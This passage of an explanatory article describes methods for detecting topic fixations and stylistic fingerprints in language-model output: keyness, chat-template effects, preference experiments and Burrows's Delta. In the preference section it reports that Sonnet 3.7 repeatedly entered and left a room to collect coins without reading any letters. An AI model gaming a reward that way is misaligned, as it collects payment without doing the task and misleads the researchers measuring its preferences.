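To check the labels, Kwon and Zou had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 relabel 32,768 of the texts. After the researchers merged variants such as "sport" and "sports", any two of the three labellers agreed on 72% to 75% of the categories, and all three agreed on 63%. Most disagreements were between neighbouring fields, such as medicine and biology. All three put more than half of GPT-OSS's texts under mathematics or programming, so that result doesn't depend on GPT-OSS labelling its own family's texts. The three models could still agree on a wrong label, though. Kwon and Zou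 looked through about 200 labels and found them reliable enough, but did not measure an error rate.

In the last step, Kwon and Zou mapped the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and are similar for texts on similar subjects. Each family had its own dense regions, including one of exam questions for Qwen, and a second embedding model produced much the same map. The positions don't depend on category names, so the map is a useful check on the labels.

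### Keyness for topics

The keyness formulas for words also work for labels if we count texts instead of words. The table compares GPT-OSS with DeepSeek, using counts estimated from the published percentages. The estimates assume 32,000 texts for each family of two models, without subtracting the 3.8% of all texts that the researchers excluded because the labeller failed or answered "unknown".

| Label | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Larger rate divided by smaller | G2 |
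|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming or mathematics | 16,544 (51.7%) | 6,368 (19.9%) | 2.6 | 7,228 |
| Religion | fewer than 16 (under 0.05%) | 1,472 (4.6%) | over 92 | over 1,920 |

As with words, G2 ranks the common technical topics first, while religion, which is rare, has the highest ratio. That ratio is as unstable as the one for Elara, and would have doubled if GPT-OSS had written eight religious texts instead of 16.

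Labelling errors also matter more for rare topics. If the labeller wrongly marked 1% of non-religious texts as religious, a model family that never wrote about religion would score 1%, and one with a true rate of 4.6% would score about 5.6%. The ratio between them would fall from infinite to less than six. Such errors must have been rarer than that in GPT-OSS's texts, because the labeller marked fewer than 0.05% of them as religious.

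These G2 values are too high because the 32,000 texts are not independent. They come from only 36 openings, each of which produced almost 900 texts per family. A more cautious test would treat the opening as the unit and count how many of the 36 led to more religious texts from DeepSeek than from GPT-OSS. Chance could not plausibly explain a count of 36, but it would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12 about 7% of the time. Kwon and Zou released the texts, so anyone can run this test.

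The small number of models limits the conclusions even more. Kwon and Zou found that models from the same family generally had similar topics, but that DeepSeek was an exception. DeepSeek's 4.6% for religion could be the average of one model at about 9% and another near zero, in which case it would be wrong to attribute the topic to the whole family.

### What the chat template changes

A chat template adds markers to each message before the model reads it, showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Chatbots normally use one, though users don't see it. Kwon and Zou left it out because it changes the result so much. With the template, a model that receives "Let's think step by step." often answers with a short question, such as "What would you like to think through step by step?"

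The template also narrows the range of topics when a model does answer. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, requested 1,024 random news items with and without the template. The bare request produced items on sports, health, politics and other subjects, while the templated request produced mostly science. Across five tuned models and nine tasks, the bare request gave more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons.

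To find out which part of the template was limiting variety, Yun and colleagues replaced the markers with meaningless ones, then with the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both changes increased variety only modestly, and it was highest with no conversational layout. They suggest that fine-tuning teaches the model to associate the layout with a narrow way of answering. If so, even a plain-text transcript could bring out the assistant's habits.

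Kwon and Zou's percentages therefore can't serve as expected rates for a real log. For example, a company that runs a DeepSeek model as a chatbot shouldn't expect 4.6% of its replies to be about religion. The percentages are more useful for identifying possible fixations, which an analyst can test by giving two models the same real prompts inside their normal templates. The bare-request method can also miss fixations that appear only with the template, such as the preference for science news.

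### Fewer topics after tuning

All 16 of Kwon and Zou's models were tuned, so their experiment can't show whether a topic came from the original training text or from later training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared a tuned model with its base model on eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Each model answered each prompt 50 times. For all eight prompts, the tuned model named fewer different topics and chose its most common topic more often. If tuning made no difference, all eight differences would go in the same direction in only 1 of 128 experiments.

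The tuned model also seems to settle on a topic before it writes the first word. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by writing the start of the answer themselves, for example "Haggis is". The tuned model's predictions for the next words were less certain when the user had asked for any food than when the user had asked about haggis. This is consistent with the model having already chosen another food. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because it had not yet chosen a food and the opening words narrowed the options.

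Karouzos and colleagues tracked the loss of variety during Olmo 3's training, using 15 tasks and a measure of difference in meaning. One version learned from the worked reasoning of two other models and lost 62% of the base model's variety during fine-tuning. Another learned from a broader set of examples and lost 38% at that stage and 23% in the preference training that followed. The two versions ended up with similar shares of the original variety, 38% and 34%. Versions that skipped both stages before reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

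Both of the narrower versions went through the same kinds of training in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues link the timing of the loss to the training examples. The comparison is imperfect because the second version started from the fine-tuned first one. They also stopped the first version from writing out its reasoning before it answered. On almost all tasks its answers became no more varied, so they concluded that the narrowing is in the model's weights. They kept the chat template in this test, so the result is compatible with the finding that a request without the template gives more variety. Without its template, a tuned model may cover more topics than it does as a chatbot but still fewer than its base model.

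A narrow range of topics is thus an ordinary result of tuning and, like the repeated choice of the name Elara for a heroine, can arise without any special interest in the topic. In the experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey, the prompt told the model to explain why it found its choice interesting, so it would have expressed interest in whatever it picked. A reader who saw only the replies could mistake this for enthusiasm.

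### Frequent topics and ability

Kwon and Zou warn against assuming that a model writes most about what it knows best, and give law as an example. GPT-OSS wrote about law less often than any other family, in under 0.2% of its texts, but it isn't necessarily worse at legal tasks. The paper cites a legal benchmark but reports no scores, so the example illustrates the warning but does little to prove it. The reasoning is still sound, because a legal question gives the model a subject and a task, which a prompt like "Actually," doesn't.

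The difficulty of the texts is a little more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 68.2% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 56.4% for DeepSeek, 35.7% for Qwen and 27.6% for Llama. These ratings don't measure correctness, so a text could be rated expert even if its solutions were wrong.

### Does Claude choose its favourite topics?

A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, so testing for one requires an alternative. If a model continues the prompt "Actually," with a sermon, that doesn't show that it prefers sermons to algebra, because it wasn't offered a choice between them.

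In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) first looked for favourite topics and then tested whether the models chose them. They gave three Claude models three open prompts, 100 times each. Another model extracted five keywords from every reply, and the researchers counted them. The table shows the two most frequent keywords for each prompt.

| Model | "Feel free to talk about anything you want" | Asked for its favourite subject or project, "if you could select anything" | The same question, "if given complete freedom" |
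|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | liminal (31), spaces (29) | consciousness (74), understanding (66) | understanding (84), consciousness (49) |
| Sonnet 4 | communication (53), AI (29) | consciousness (80), experience (55) | consciousness (79), understanding (63) |
| Sonnet 3.7 | evolution (55), communication (44) | AI (78), creativity (49) | creativity (44), language (40) |

The first prompt lets the model talk, while the other two ask what it would like to talk about, and the answers differ. Opus 4 named consciousness in most replies to the second prompt, but the word wasn't among its ten most frequent keywords for the first, where it wrote about ocean life and liminal spaces, such as tidal pools. Tagliabue and Dung noticed that these replies often hinted at experience and awareness without naming them, and they recommend classifying replies by meaning instead of by keyword. The keyword count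 also lists "liminal" and "spaces" separately, although they often came from one phrase.

The choice test used a text-based environment with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had one each of coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. After previewing every letter on a tour, the model could move between rooms, read letters and answer them. Each model had ten free sessions, ten in which rooms charged coins for entry and ten in which they paid coins. The favourite-topics room charged the most (20 coins, against 2 for the criticism room) and paid the least (2 coins, against 20).

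| Share of letters read in the favourite room | Free | Entry costs coins | Entry earns coins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

A model with no preference would read about 25% of its letters in each room. In the free sessions, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the topics they had talked about, too consistently over ten sessions to be chance. Sonnet 3.7 had named favourite topics just as readily, but it spread its reading evenly. A model's stated preferences can therefore predict its choices for one version of Claude and not for another.

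The sessions with coins are harder to interpret. Tagliabue and Dung argue that a share near 25% still points to a strong preference, since a tenfold price difference should have driven it towards zero. But the price hardly limited Opus 4, which finished the cost sessions with at least 128 coins wherever the final balance was recorded. Every model started these sessions with 200 coins, which could only buy entry, and one payment of 20 coins gave access to all 20 letters in the favourite room.

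The published shares include the four letters that each model read before it learned about the coins. If Sonnet 4 chose those four as it did in the free sessions, about 2.2 of them came from its favourite room. It read an average of 2.5 letters from that room in the sessions with rewards, so only about 0.3 of the 6.1 letters it read after learning about the coins came from there, or about 5%. The same calculation gives about 27% for Opus 4. On these estimates, the rewards nearly eliminated Sonnet 4's preference, while Opus 4 still read letters on its favourite topics about as often as an even split would predict.

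Some models also collected coins without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the criticism room and earned an average of 1,150 coins per session. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that this was possible because the experiment paid models for entering a room, not for reading. Choosing philosophy over insults and repetitive tasks doesn't show that a model prefers consciousness to, say, marine biology. A stricter test would fill one of the other rooms with a different model's favourite topics.

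### Free time and forced choices

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten companies. Each model wrote 20 essays on topics it chose and had 20 "free time" sessions of up to ten turns, with a terminal and web access.

The essays varied less in tone than in subject. A labelling model classed the tone of 336 of the 400 (84%) as "contemplative", and the next most common tone, "whimsical", applied to only 19. The two most common subjects, memory and attention, accounted for 38 and 28 essays. When given tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw Mandelbrot sets and run Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complex patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. If the essays revealed what these models are drawn to, we might expect some of them to look up research on memory on the web. A model's favourite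 subject seems to depend on the kind of output it is producing.

In three further experiments, the models had to choose between two tasks and then start on their choice. The most relevant experiment used 180 real questions from Quora, in nine categories, and 20 "leisure" questions. A language model wrote the leisure questions by reading the free essays and inventing a question that each essay might have answered. Every model made 900 choices between questions from different categories.

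Nearly all the models chose leisure questions most often, followed by requests to explain a concept and requests for troubleshooting. They avoided requests for recommendations and ethical judgments. The top and bottom categories were usually more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. At a gap of 600 points, the top category would be chosen over the bottom one about 97% of the time. The models largely agreed, with a median correlation of 0.79 between their rankings of the categories.

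What the models write about when free partly matches what they choose. But troubleshooting ranked near the top of their choices, although they seldom wrote anything instructive in their free essays. An analyst who inferred preferences from the essays alone would have missed the preference for troubleshooting.

In one of the other two experiments, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task. They picked the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones. In the other experiment, they chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, but the models agreed less, with a median correlation of 0.53.

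The order of the options strongly affected some models' choices. For the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and corrected for it statistically, but when a model nearly always takes the first option, its choices give little evidence of which tasks it prefers.

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Their evidence is weak, because they had no base models for comparison and no access to the training data. They also had no human baseline, and people told to write about anything they like might be contemplative too.

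Writing quality could also explain the leisure result. A language model wrote all 20 leisure questions, while people wrote the other 180, and the study found separately that models prefer well-written questions. The instructions asked for casual and sometimes ungrammatical wording, which reduces the difference but may not remove it. Some leisure questions were also close to another popular category, requests to explain a concept. For example, one asked what is so special about fungi. To separate these explanations, researchers could have the same model write questions based on ordinary chatbot replies on similar subjects, then see whether the 20 models still choose the questions that came from their essays.

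## Telling models apart by their writing: style separated from topic

When given almost no prompt, different models write about different subjects. Giving them the same prompts removes most of that difference, but a trained classifier can still tell which model wrote a reply. Authorship researchers have long tried to separate style from topic, and their methods can help show whether a model's overuse of a word is an isolated habit or part of a wider difference in style.

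### Naming the model behind a reply

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies to the same prompts from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on 10,000 replies from each model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

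To find out what the classifier was using, they changed the replies in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the replies | What the change removes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | nothing | 97.1% |
| Without punctuation or formatting | layout and punctuation | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | word order as well | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | the words themselves | 39.1% |
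| Paraphrased by another model | much of the exact wording | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | the English wording | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | wording, layout and most detail | 58.1% |
| Formatting only | all the text | 73.1% |

Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the argument, so the 88.9% accuracy must come mostly from which words each model uses and how often. Shuffling the letters removes that information too. Accuracy is then 39.1%, still almost twice what guessing would give, perhaps because shuffling doesn't change the length of a reply.

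Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning matters more than exact wording. But a paraphrase usually keeps the order of points, amount of detail and approximate length, so the test doesn't fully isolate meaning. A summary loses most of these, and accuracy falls to 58.1%. That is still nearly three times the guessing rate, so the models' responses probably also differ in content.

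Translation can also help show whether a suspected fixation is a matter of topic or style. A habit of bringing up Mark Fisher would still be visible in a Chinese translation, while a fondness for the word "delve" would largely disappear.

### The same task with newer models

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested this type of classifier on five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. They trained it on about 30,000 texts per family, all from the oldest of four versions. The texts were only 90 to 220 words long.

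| Test texts | 2025 classifier | Ko and colleagues' method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same versions and kinds of text as in training | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text, with a persona in the system prompt | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Newer versions of the models | 72.0% | 84.3% |
| Both changes | 65.3% | 74.3% |

The paper's own method learns how each model family writes and picks the family most likely to have produced a given text. Both methods lost far more accuracy from a new model version than from a new persona and kind of text combined. A classifier trained on last year's Claude may therefore fail to recognise this year's.

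The strongest chatbots can now tell models apart by their writing without special training. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They showed Claude Fable 5.2 one text at a time, with no list of candidates. It named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35.1% of texts by other companies' models. It rarely named the exact model, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

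Despite the 99.8% figure, Fable was right about only 51% of the 587 texts it attributed to Anthropic, because many of them were by Chinese models. An analyst who uses a chatbot to sort a mixed log needs to check both figures.

### Burrows's Delta step by step

Stylometry grew out of disputes over who wrote a text. In 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a study of 12 *Federalist Papers*, political essays that both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had claimed. The two men wrote similarly about the same questions, but Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words and Madison hardly ever used it. Counts of this and other common words pointed to Madison for all 12.

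In 2002, the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simple measure of stylistic distance called Delta. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the most frequent words in all the texts together. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives 50 to 500 words as the usual range.
2. Calculate the rate of each word in each text.
3. Turn each rate into a z-score by subtracting the word's average rate across the texts and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies between texts.
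4. For each pair of texts, take the difference between the two z-scores for every word, ignore any minus sign, and average the differences.

With n words on the list, the formula for texts A and B is:

Delta = (1/n) × the sum, over all n words, of |z in A − z in B|

In this invented example, A and B are samples from two known models, and X is a log from an unknown one. The first three columns of numbers are rates per 1,000 words, and the last three are the z-scores.

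| Word | A | B | X | z in A | z in B | z in X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| the | 60 | 44 | 52 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| of | 31 | 27 | 23 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| and | 24 | 27 | 30 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| but | 3 | 5 | 7 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

For "the", the average is 52 and the standard deviation is 8, so the z-score in A is (60 − 52)/8 = 1. The differences between A and X are 1, 2, 2 and 2, which gives a Delta of 7/4 = 1.75. Between B and X, all four differences are 1, so Delta is 1.00. X is therefore closer to B than to A. B might not be the source, since one candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if the real source is missing from the comparison.

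The z-scores keep the most common words from dominating. B and X differ by 8 uses of "the" per 1,000 words and only 2 uses of "but", yet both differences count equally because "but" varies less between texts. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) notes that subtracting one z-score from another cancels out the average in step 3. Delta is therefore the average difference in rates, measured in standard deviations.

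A Delta of 1.00 has no fixed meaning, because the standard deviations depend on which texts the analyst included. To judge whether a distance between models is large, the analyst needs to know the typical distance between samples of the same model's writing. Desai and colleagues measured distance using 150 common words and 16 features such as dashes, question marks and sentence length. They split each model's texts into two random halves and found a distance of about 0.2 between the halves. On the same scale, most of the newest releases from four Chinese companies were between 0.21 and 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model.

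### Why common words, and what they still reveal about the subject

Most of the words on such a list are function words, like articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Analysts who study topics usually delete them. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that stylometry favors them because they appear everywhere, depend relatively little on topic and are hard for a writer to control consistently.

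Function words still depend on topic to some extent. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) describes a study of two Greek journalists who wrote about both culture and politics. Four of ten common function words varied significantly with the topic. Recipes and essays are likely to differ in the same way, since recipes need fewer words like "although".

A change of genre can make writers harder to identify than a change of topic does. In another study that Wang discusses, 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. A program trained on five topics identified the writers on the sixth with 94% accuracy, but one trained on five genres was only 82% accurate on the sixth. Wang also cites an argument that stylometry mostly detects small differences of register, meaning the way people adjust their language to a situation. On this view, two newspaper columnists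 may be easy to tell apart because one tells stories and the other explains. Instructing a chatbot to be playful or concise in its system prompt also changes its register, so two logs can differ in style even if the same model wrote both.

The same problem arises in the search for personal phrases. One researcher looked for "Blairisms", word combinations typical of Tony Blair, in three million words of text. Most of the combinations that seemed personal were in fact typical of the register. The researcher therefore had to check whether Blair preferred them to their synonyms and whether other speakers in similar situations used them too. An analyst can apply the first check to a chatbot by comparing how often it uses "delve into" with how often it uses "explore" and "examine".

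### How to hide the topic

The simplest method is to calculate Delta from a fixed list of function words. Another method is culling, which removes words missing from too many texts. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) gives the example of keeping only words found in at least 70% of texts, and also removes pronouns. In chat logs, pronoun use depends heavily on the task, with "you" common in advice and "she" in stories.

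A third method replaces each less common word with a placeholder. "The goblin in your spreadsheet is a stray comma" becomes "The X in your X is a X X". This keeps the sentence's length and the order of its grammatical words but hides words that reveal its topic, such as "goblin" and "spreadsheet".

Masking matters most when each model has written mainly about one subject. If one model's logs are mostly about programming and another's mostly about travel, a classifier can score well by recognising the subject. Wang describes an experiment that created this situation with fan fiction, then swapped the writers' subjects in the test. A classifier based on three-character sequences fell from 100% accuracy to 44.6%. In a milder version, where training included a few examples of the reverse pairing, a different classifier that used placeholders lost less than four percentage points.

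An analyst can check the masking by trying to predict the topic from the masked text. If a program can still tell programming replies from travel advice, the masked text still reveals something about the topic. In the Greek study, measures of style identified the topic 79.5% of the time. Keeping only the 22 measures that seemed independent of topic lowered that figure to 49%, no better than a coin toss, while accuracy in identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%.

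### One word or a whole voice

Keyness finds the words whose frequency changed in a set of logs, and Delta on masked text shows whether the rest of the writing changed too. Suppose an assistant starts using the word "lantern" more often in its fourth week. These invented figures show two ways this could happen.

| Week | "lantern" per million words | Delta from week 1, first history | Delta from week 1, second history |
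|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | – | – |
| 2 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

In the first history, the assistant's grammar and sentence habits changed in the same week. The company may have replaced the model without announcing it, as Xiaomi did with MiMo, or introduced a new persona or system prompt. A keyness list for weeks 4 and 5 would probably show many other changes besides "lantern".

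In the second history, the voice stayed the same, so the analyst should look for a narrower cause, such as one prolific user, a document that the assistant consults, or an instruction that mentions lanterns. If there is no such cause, a narrow fixation becomes more likely, although the cause could still be a small update to the model that affected few other words.

Delta can't distinguish a new model from a new system prompt. To separate their effects, the analyst can send the same user prompts to both models under both system prompts and compare the four sets of replies. A change in the mix of users' tasks can also change the average style. For example, a chatbot will write fewer essays when schools close. Each week's sample should therefore contain the same mix of tasks.

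Weekly averages can hide a change that affects only part of the traffic. If a tenth of users switch to a new persona, the average moves only about a tenth of the way towards that persona's style. The analyst can instead join the replies each user received into larger blocks and calculate Delta between the blocks. If the blocks fall into two groups and "lantern" is common in only one, the analyst can then check which model, persona and system prompt that group used.

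### Testing for a fixation after matching on style

Suppose two models each write in both a playful and a plain style, and both use "goblin" ten times as often in the playful style. The target log is 80% playful by word count, and the baseline log is 20% playful.

| "goblin" per million words | Target | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Playful replies | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Plain replies | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
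| All replies | 41 | 14 | 2.9 |

The overall ratio of 2.9 comes entirely from the mix of styles. To correct for this, the analyst cuts both logs into blocks of several thousand words and masks the content words. The analyst pairs each target block with the baseline block that has the lowest Delta, sets aside target blocks without a close match, and compares the rate of "goblin" within the pairs. The ratio would then fall to about 1. If the target model used the word three times as often as the baseline in both styles, the overall ratio would be 8.8 and the matched ratio would be about 3.

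If the word under study is "goblin", the style profile has to exclude it and related words such as "gremlin". Otherwise, the matching would favour baseline blocks that also mention goblins often, which would hide the fixation.

Blocks should also come from the same kind of task, because few features of style are equally informative across genres. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared human writing with texts by eight models in five genres. Only two of its 14 features were consistently important for telling human and AI writing apart. These were the variety of the vocabulary and its entropy, which is higher when a text uses its words more evenly. The importance of the other features depended heavily on the genre and the model.

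Regression is an alternative when few blocks match. Desai and colleagues wanted to know whether the newest Chinese models resembled Claude or GPT only because many recent models share a dense style. They measured density with six features, such as strings of three or more nouns, and removed the part of each stylistic measure that density could predict. When they recalculated Delta, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model. The same approach could estimate whether a model uses "goblin" more than its general style predicts.

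Both methods can remove real differences between models. OpenAI's reward for a playful personality probably made ChatGPT both more playful and more likely to mention goblins. Matching on playfulness would show whether ChatGPT uses the word more than other playful writers do. An unmatched comparison is better for measuring how much the reward increased goblin mentions, because part of that increase came with the playful style and matching would remove it.

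### How much text Delta needs

In *Does Size Matter?*, Eder (2010) tested Delta on samples of increasing length from novels by known authors. With 63 English novels, samples under 5,000 words gave poor results, and those under 3,000 were "simply disastrous". Latin prose needed only about 2,500 words. Samples of words picked at random from a whole novel worked better than continuous passages of the same length, perhaps because a passage may be all dialogue or all description.

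In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, Eder tested 100 English novels and found that the minimum sample length depends on the book. Fewer than 2,000 words were enough for Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, but Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* was attributed to the wrong author at every length. For disputed texts, Eder suggests drawing 100 samples from the text and checking whether they all point to the same author. Agreement is measured by squaring each author's share of the samples and adding the results, much like the probability that two characters in a model's stories share a name. The sum is 0.82 if 90 samples point to one author and ten to another, but only 0.25 if the samples are divided equally among four authors. A low value suggests that the nearest author may be wrong.

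Most chatbot replies are far shorter than these samples. If a model uses "but" five times per 1,000 words, a 200-word reply will contain it once on average. By chance, about 37% of such replies will have none, giving a measured rate of zero, and about 26% will have two or more, giving at least double the true rate. In a 5,000-word sample, the expected count is 25, and the measured rate will usually be between three and seven per 1,000 words.

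Joining replies into longer samples solves much of this problem. Eder built samples of 8,192 words from pieces ranging from two words to 4,096, and every size gave acceptable results. For a chatbot, 25 replies of 200 words make a 5,000-word sample. The replies should come from different conversations but from the same model, persona and kind of task, because a mixture of two styles may resemble neither. The analyst should also use samples of equal length when measuring a model's distance from itself, since shorter samples are noisier and so tend to be further apart.

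Classifiers trained on many examples need much less text. The texts in Ko and colleagues' study were all under 220 words. Sun and colleagues asked four small open models for replies of at most 100 words, and their classifier identified which model wrote a reply 93.0% of the time. With the five chatbots, a classifier given only the first token of a reply, usually a word or part of one, was about 50% accurate.

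These results are compatible with Eder's because the conditions were different. The classifiers had thousands of training texts for each of a few models and could use every word in a reply, while Eder's experiments relied on common words and had many more possible authors. *T5 meets Tybalt* (2023), a study of early modern plays, similarly found that a variant of Delta was more accurate on longer passages. Language models trained for the task did remarkably well on passages of 5 to 450 words, but they also made confident mistakes.

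For fixations, this means Delta can describe a batch of replies but not a single one. If a strange name appears in three short replies, Delta can't show from their style that a different model wrote them. A trained classifier might, if its training data included the right model version.

### What a classifier's success doesn't show

High accuracy may come from formatting. Sun and colleagues distinguished the five chatbots with 73.1% accuracy using only formatting elements such as headings, lists and bold text. In the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 and other models often recognised GPT by its curly quotation marks and Claude by the spaces around its dashes. If a website changes quotation marks when it saves a conversation, text from one model could appear to come from two. Analysts should standardise quotation marks and dash spacing and remove formatting before they compare wording.

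Length can mislead a classifier in the same way. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports that ChatGPT's answers tend to be longer than people's answers to the same prompts. A detector trained on such text may label long human answers as machine-written.

Even after these corrections, the features that best identify a model need not be fixations. Sun and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on single words and two-word phrases, and it reached 85.5% accuracy. The most useful features for ChatGPT included "such as", "certainly" and "overall", and those for Claude included "according to" and "based on". Some of these may be verbal tics, but they are not topics. Claude also stood out by using "the", "and" and "of" less than the other models did, which is not a fixation either.

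A strong fixation can also be almost useless for identification. Suppose one model mentions goblins in one of every 200 replies, and another never does. The ratio of their rates is infinite, but a classifier that used only this word on equal numbers of replies from each would be right 50.25% of the time, barely better than guessing, because 199 of every 200 replies from the first model contain no goblins. Training a classifier is a poor way to search for fixations because it favours small differences that appear in nearly every reply, while a fixation may be large but rare.

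A recognisable voice also doesn't show that a model is preoccupied with a subject. Sun and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, one on replies by Llama and the other on replies by Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy was only 59.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the difference in voice came from the example replies, and a model can learn such a voice without acquiring a favourite subject.

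A model trained on another's replies may copy its fixations along with its style. According to US agencies cited by Desai and colleagues, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude. If the two models shared a favourite philosopher, their similar style would be a reason to suspect that one had learned the habit from the other, and to check whether earlier Kimi models had it too.

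## "Load-bearing" on GitHub: a full analysis and the choices behind it

The classifiers that tell chatbots apart learned from texts labelled by source, but most large collections of text have no such labels. In 2026 Louis Abraham analysed 47,464 pull request descriptions from GitHub, a website where programmers store and collaborate on code. A pull request proposes a change to a project's code, and its description explains the change. A coding agent can write the description, but the request may appear under the account of the person who runs the agent.

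Abraham sorted the descriptions into eight groups by their vocabulary. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026, according to the project's readme, which Gruber (2026) quotes. Abraham named the project after "load-bearing", a building term that coding agents often apply to code, as in "a load-bearing assumption". The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* explains that people call this style "Claudish", although other companies' agents write in it too. The words come from existing technical fields, but the agents use them unusually often and pack them densely.

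### Choosing the texts

For each day, Abraham took pull requests from a five-minute window at a random time. Five minutes is long enough to give a large sample. *The LLMs yearn for the spines* (Wayne, 2026) puts the number of public pull requests in the first eight months of 2026 at about 110 million, or about 1,600 every five minutes. The random time matters more than the length of the window, because a window at noon in London every day would include many Europeans at work but few Californians, most of whom would be asleep.

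Bursts of activity can distort a short window. If someone runs a script that opens 200 pull requests within a minute, the window will contain either all of them or none. Abraham therefore removed bots and kept at most three texts per author per week. The final sample averages between 500 and 600 texts a week, so no author can supply much more than 0.5% of a week's texts.

Removing bots doesn't remove coding agents that work under a person's account. The project's page, as hrbrmstr (2026) quotes it, therefore describes the 45% as a share of "human-attributed" pull requests. Because of the limit per author, a programmer whose agent opens 40 pull requests a week counts for at most three, the same as a colleague who writes three by hand. If people who use agents open more pull requests than others, the style's share of all pull requests is probably higher than its share of the sample.

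Wayne's own check shows what can happen without such a limit. After noticing the word "spine" in several AI-generated specifications, Wayne searched GitHub for pull requests with "spine" in the title. There were over 17,000 in the first eight months of 2026, about 20 times as many as in all of 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown only about 1.5 times, so the word's rate had risen about 13-fold. Wayne jokes that one person might have submitted 15,000 of these to a chiropractor's project, but ignores the possibility. The word is also still rare, appearing in about one title in 6,500.

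An earlier version of Abraham's study used a different data source, and records missing from that source produced a false result. For example, if 100 of 1,000 texts in a month belong to some group and 600 of the other 900 go missing, the group's share rises from 10% to 25% although nobody has changed how they write. More data of the same kind would not help, because the gaps would affect it too. Before looking at any words, an analyst can plot the number of texts per day, their average length and the number of different authors, and treat a sudden step in any of these as a reason to suspect the records.

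### Choosing the words

Abraham also required each word to reach a minimum spread across accounts. Two examples show the effect of this rule.

| Word | Texts | Accounts | Texts per account | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| load-bearing | 93 | 92 | 1.0 | kept |
| pullrequest | 201 | 17 | 11.8 | dropped |

A minimum number of texts would have favoured "pullrequest", which perhaps came from a template shared by a few accounts. The limit of three texts per account a week doesn't filter it out either, since 17 accounts at the limit could produce 201 texts in four weeks. The rule is a simple measure of dispersion across accounts.

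The table also shows that "load-bearing" is rare, occurring in about one of every 510 descriptions. A month's sample contains roughly 2,400 texts, so the growing group's 45% share is about 1,080. Even if all 93 texts with "load-bearing" came from a single month and belonged to this group, more than nine in ten of the group's texts that month would not contain the word. The group depends on a whole vocabulary, and "load-bearing", its best-known word, is mainly a label for it.

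### Sorting the texts by vocabulary

Abraham used k-means, a standard method for dividing data into a chosen number of groups, and measured the difference between a text and a group with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The method works as follows:

1. Turn each text into a list of shares. If four of a text's ten counted words are "fix", the share of "fix" is 0.4.
2. Choose eight starting profiles, each of which is also a list of word shares.
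3. Calculate the divergence between each text and each profile, and assign the text to the profile with the smallest divergence.
4. Replace each profile with the average of the texts now assigned to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the groups stop changing.

With p for a word's share in the text and q for its share in the profile, the formula is:

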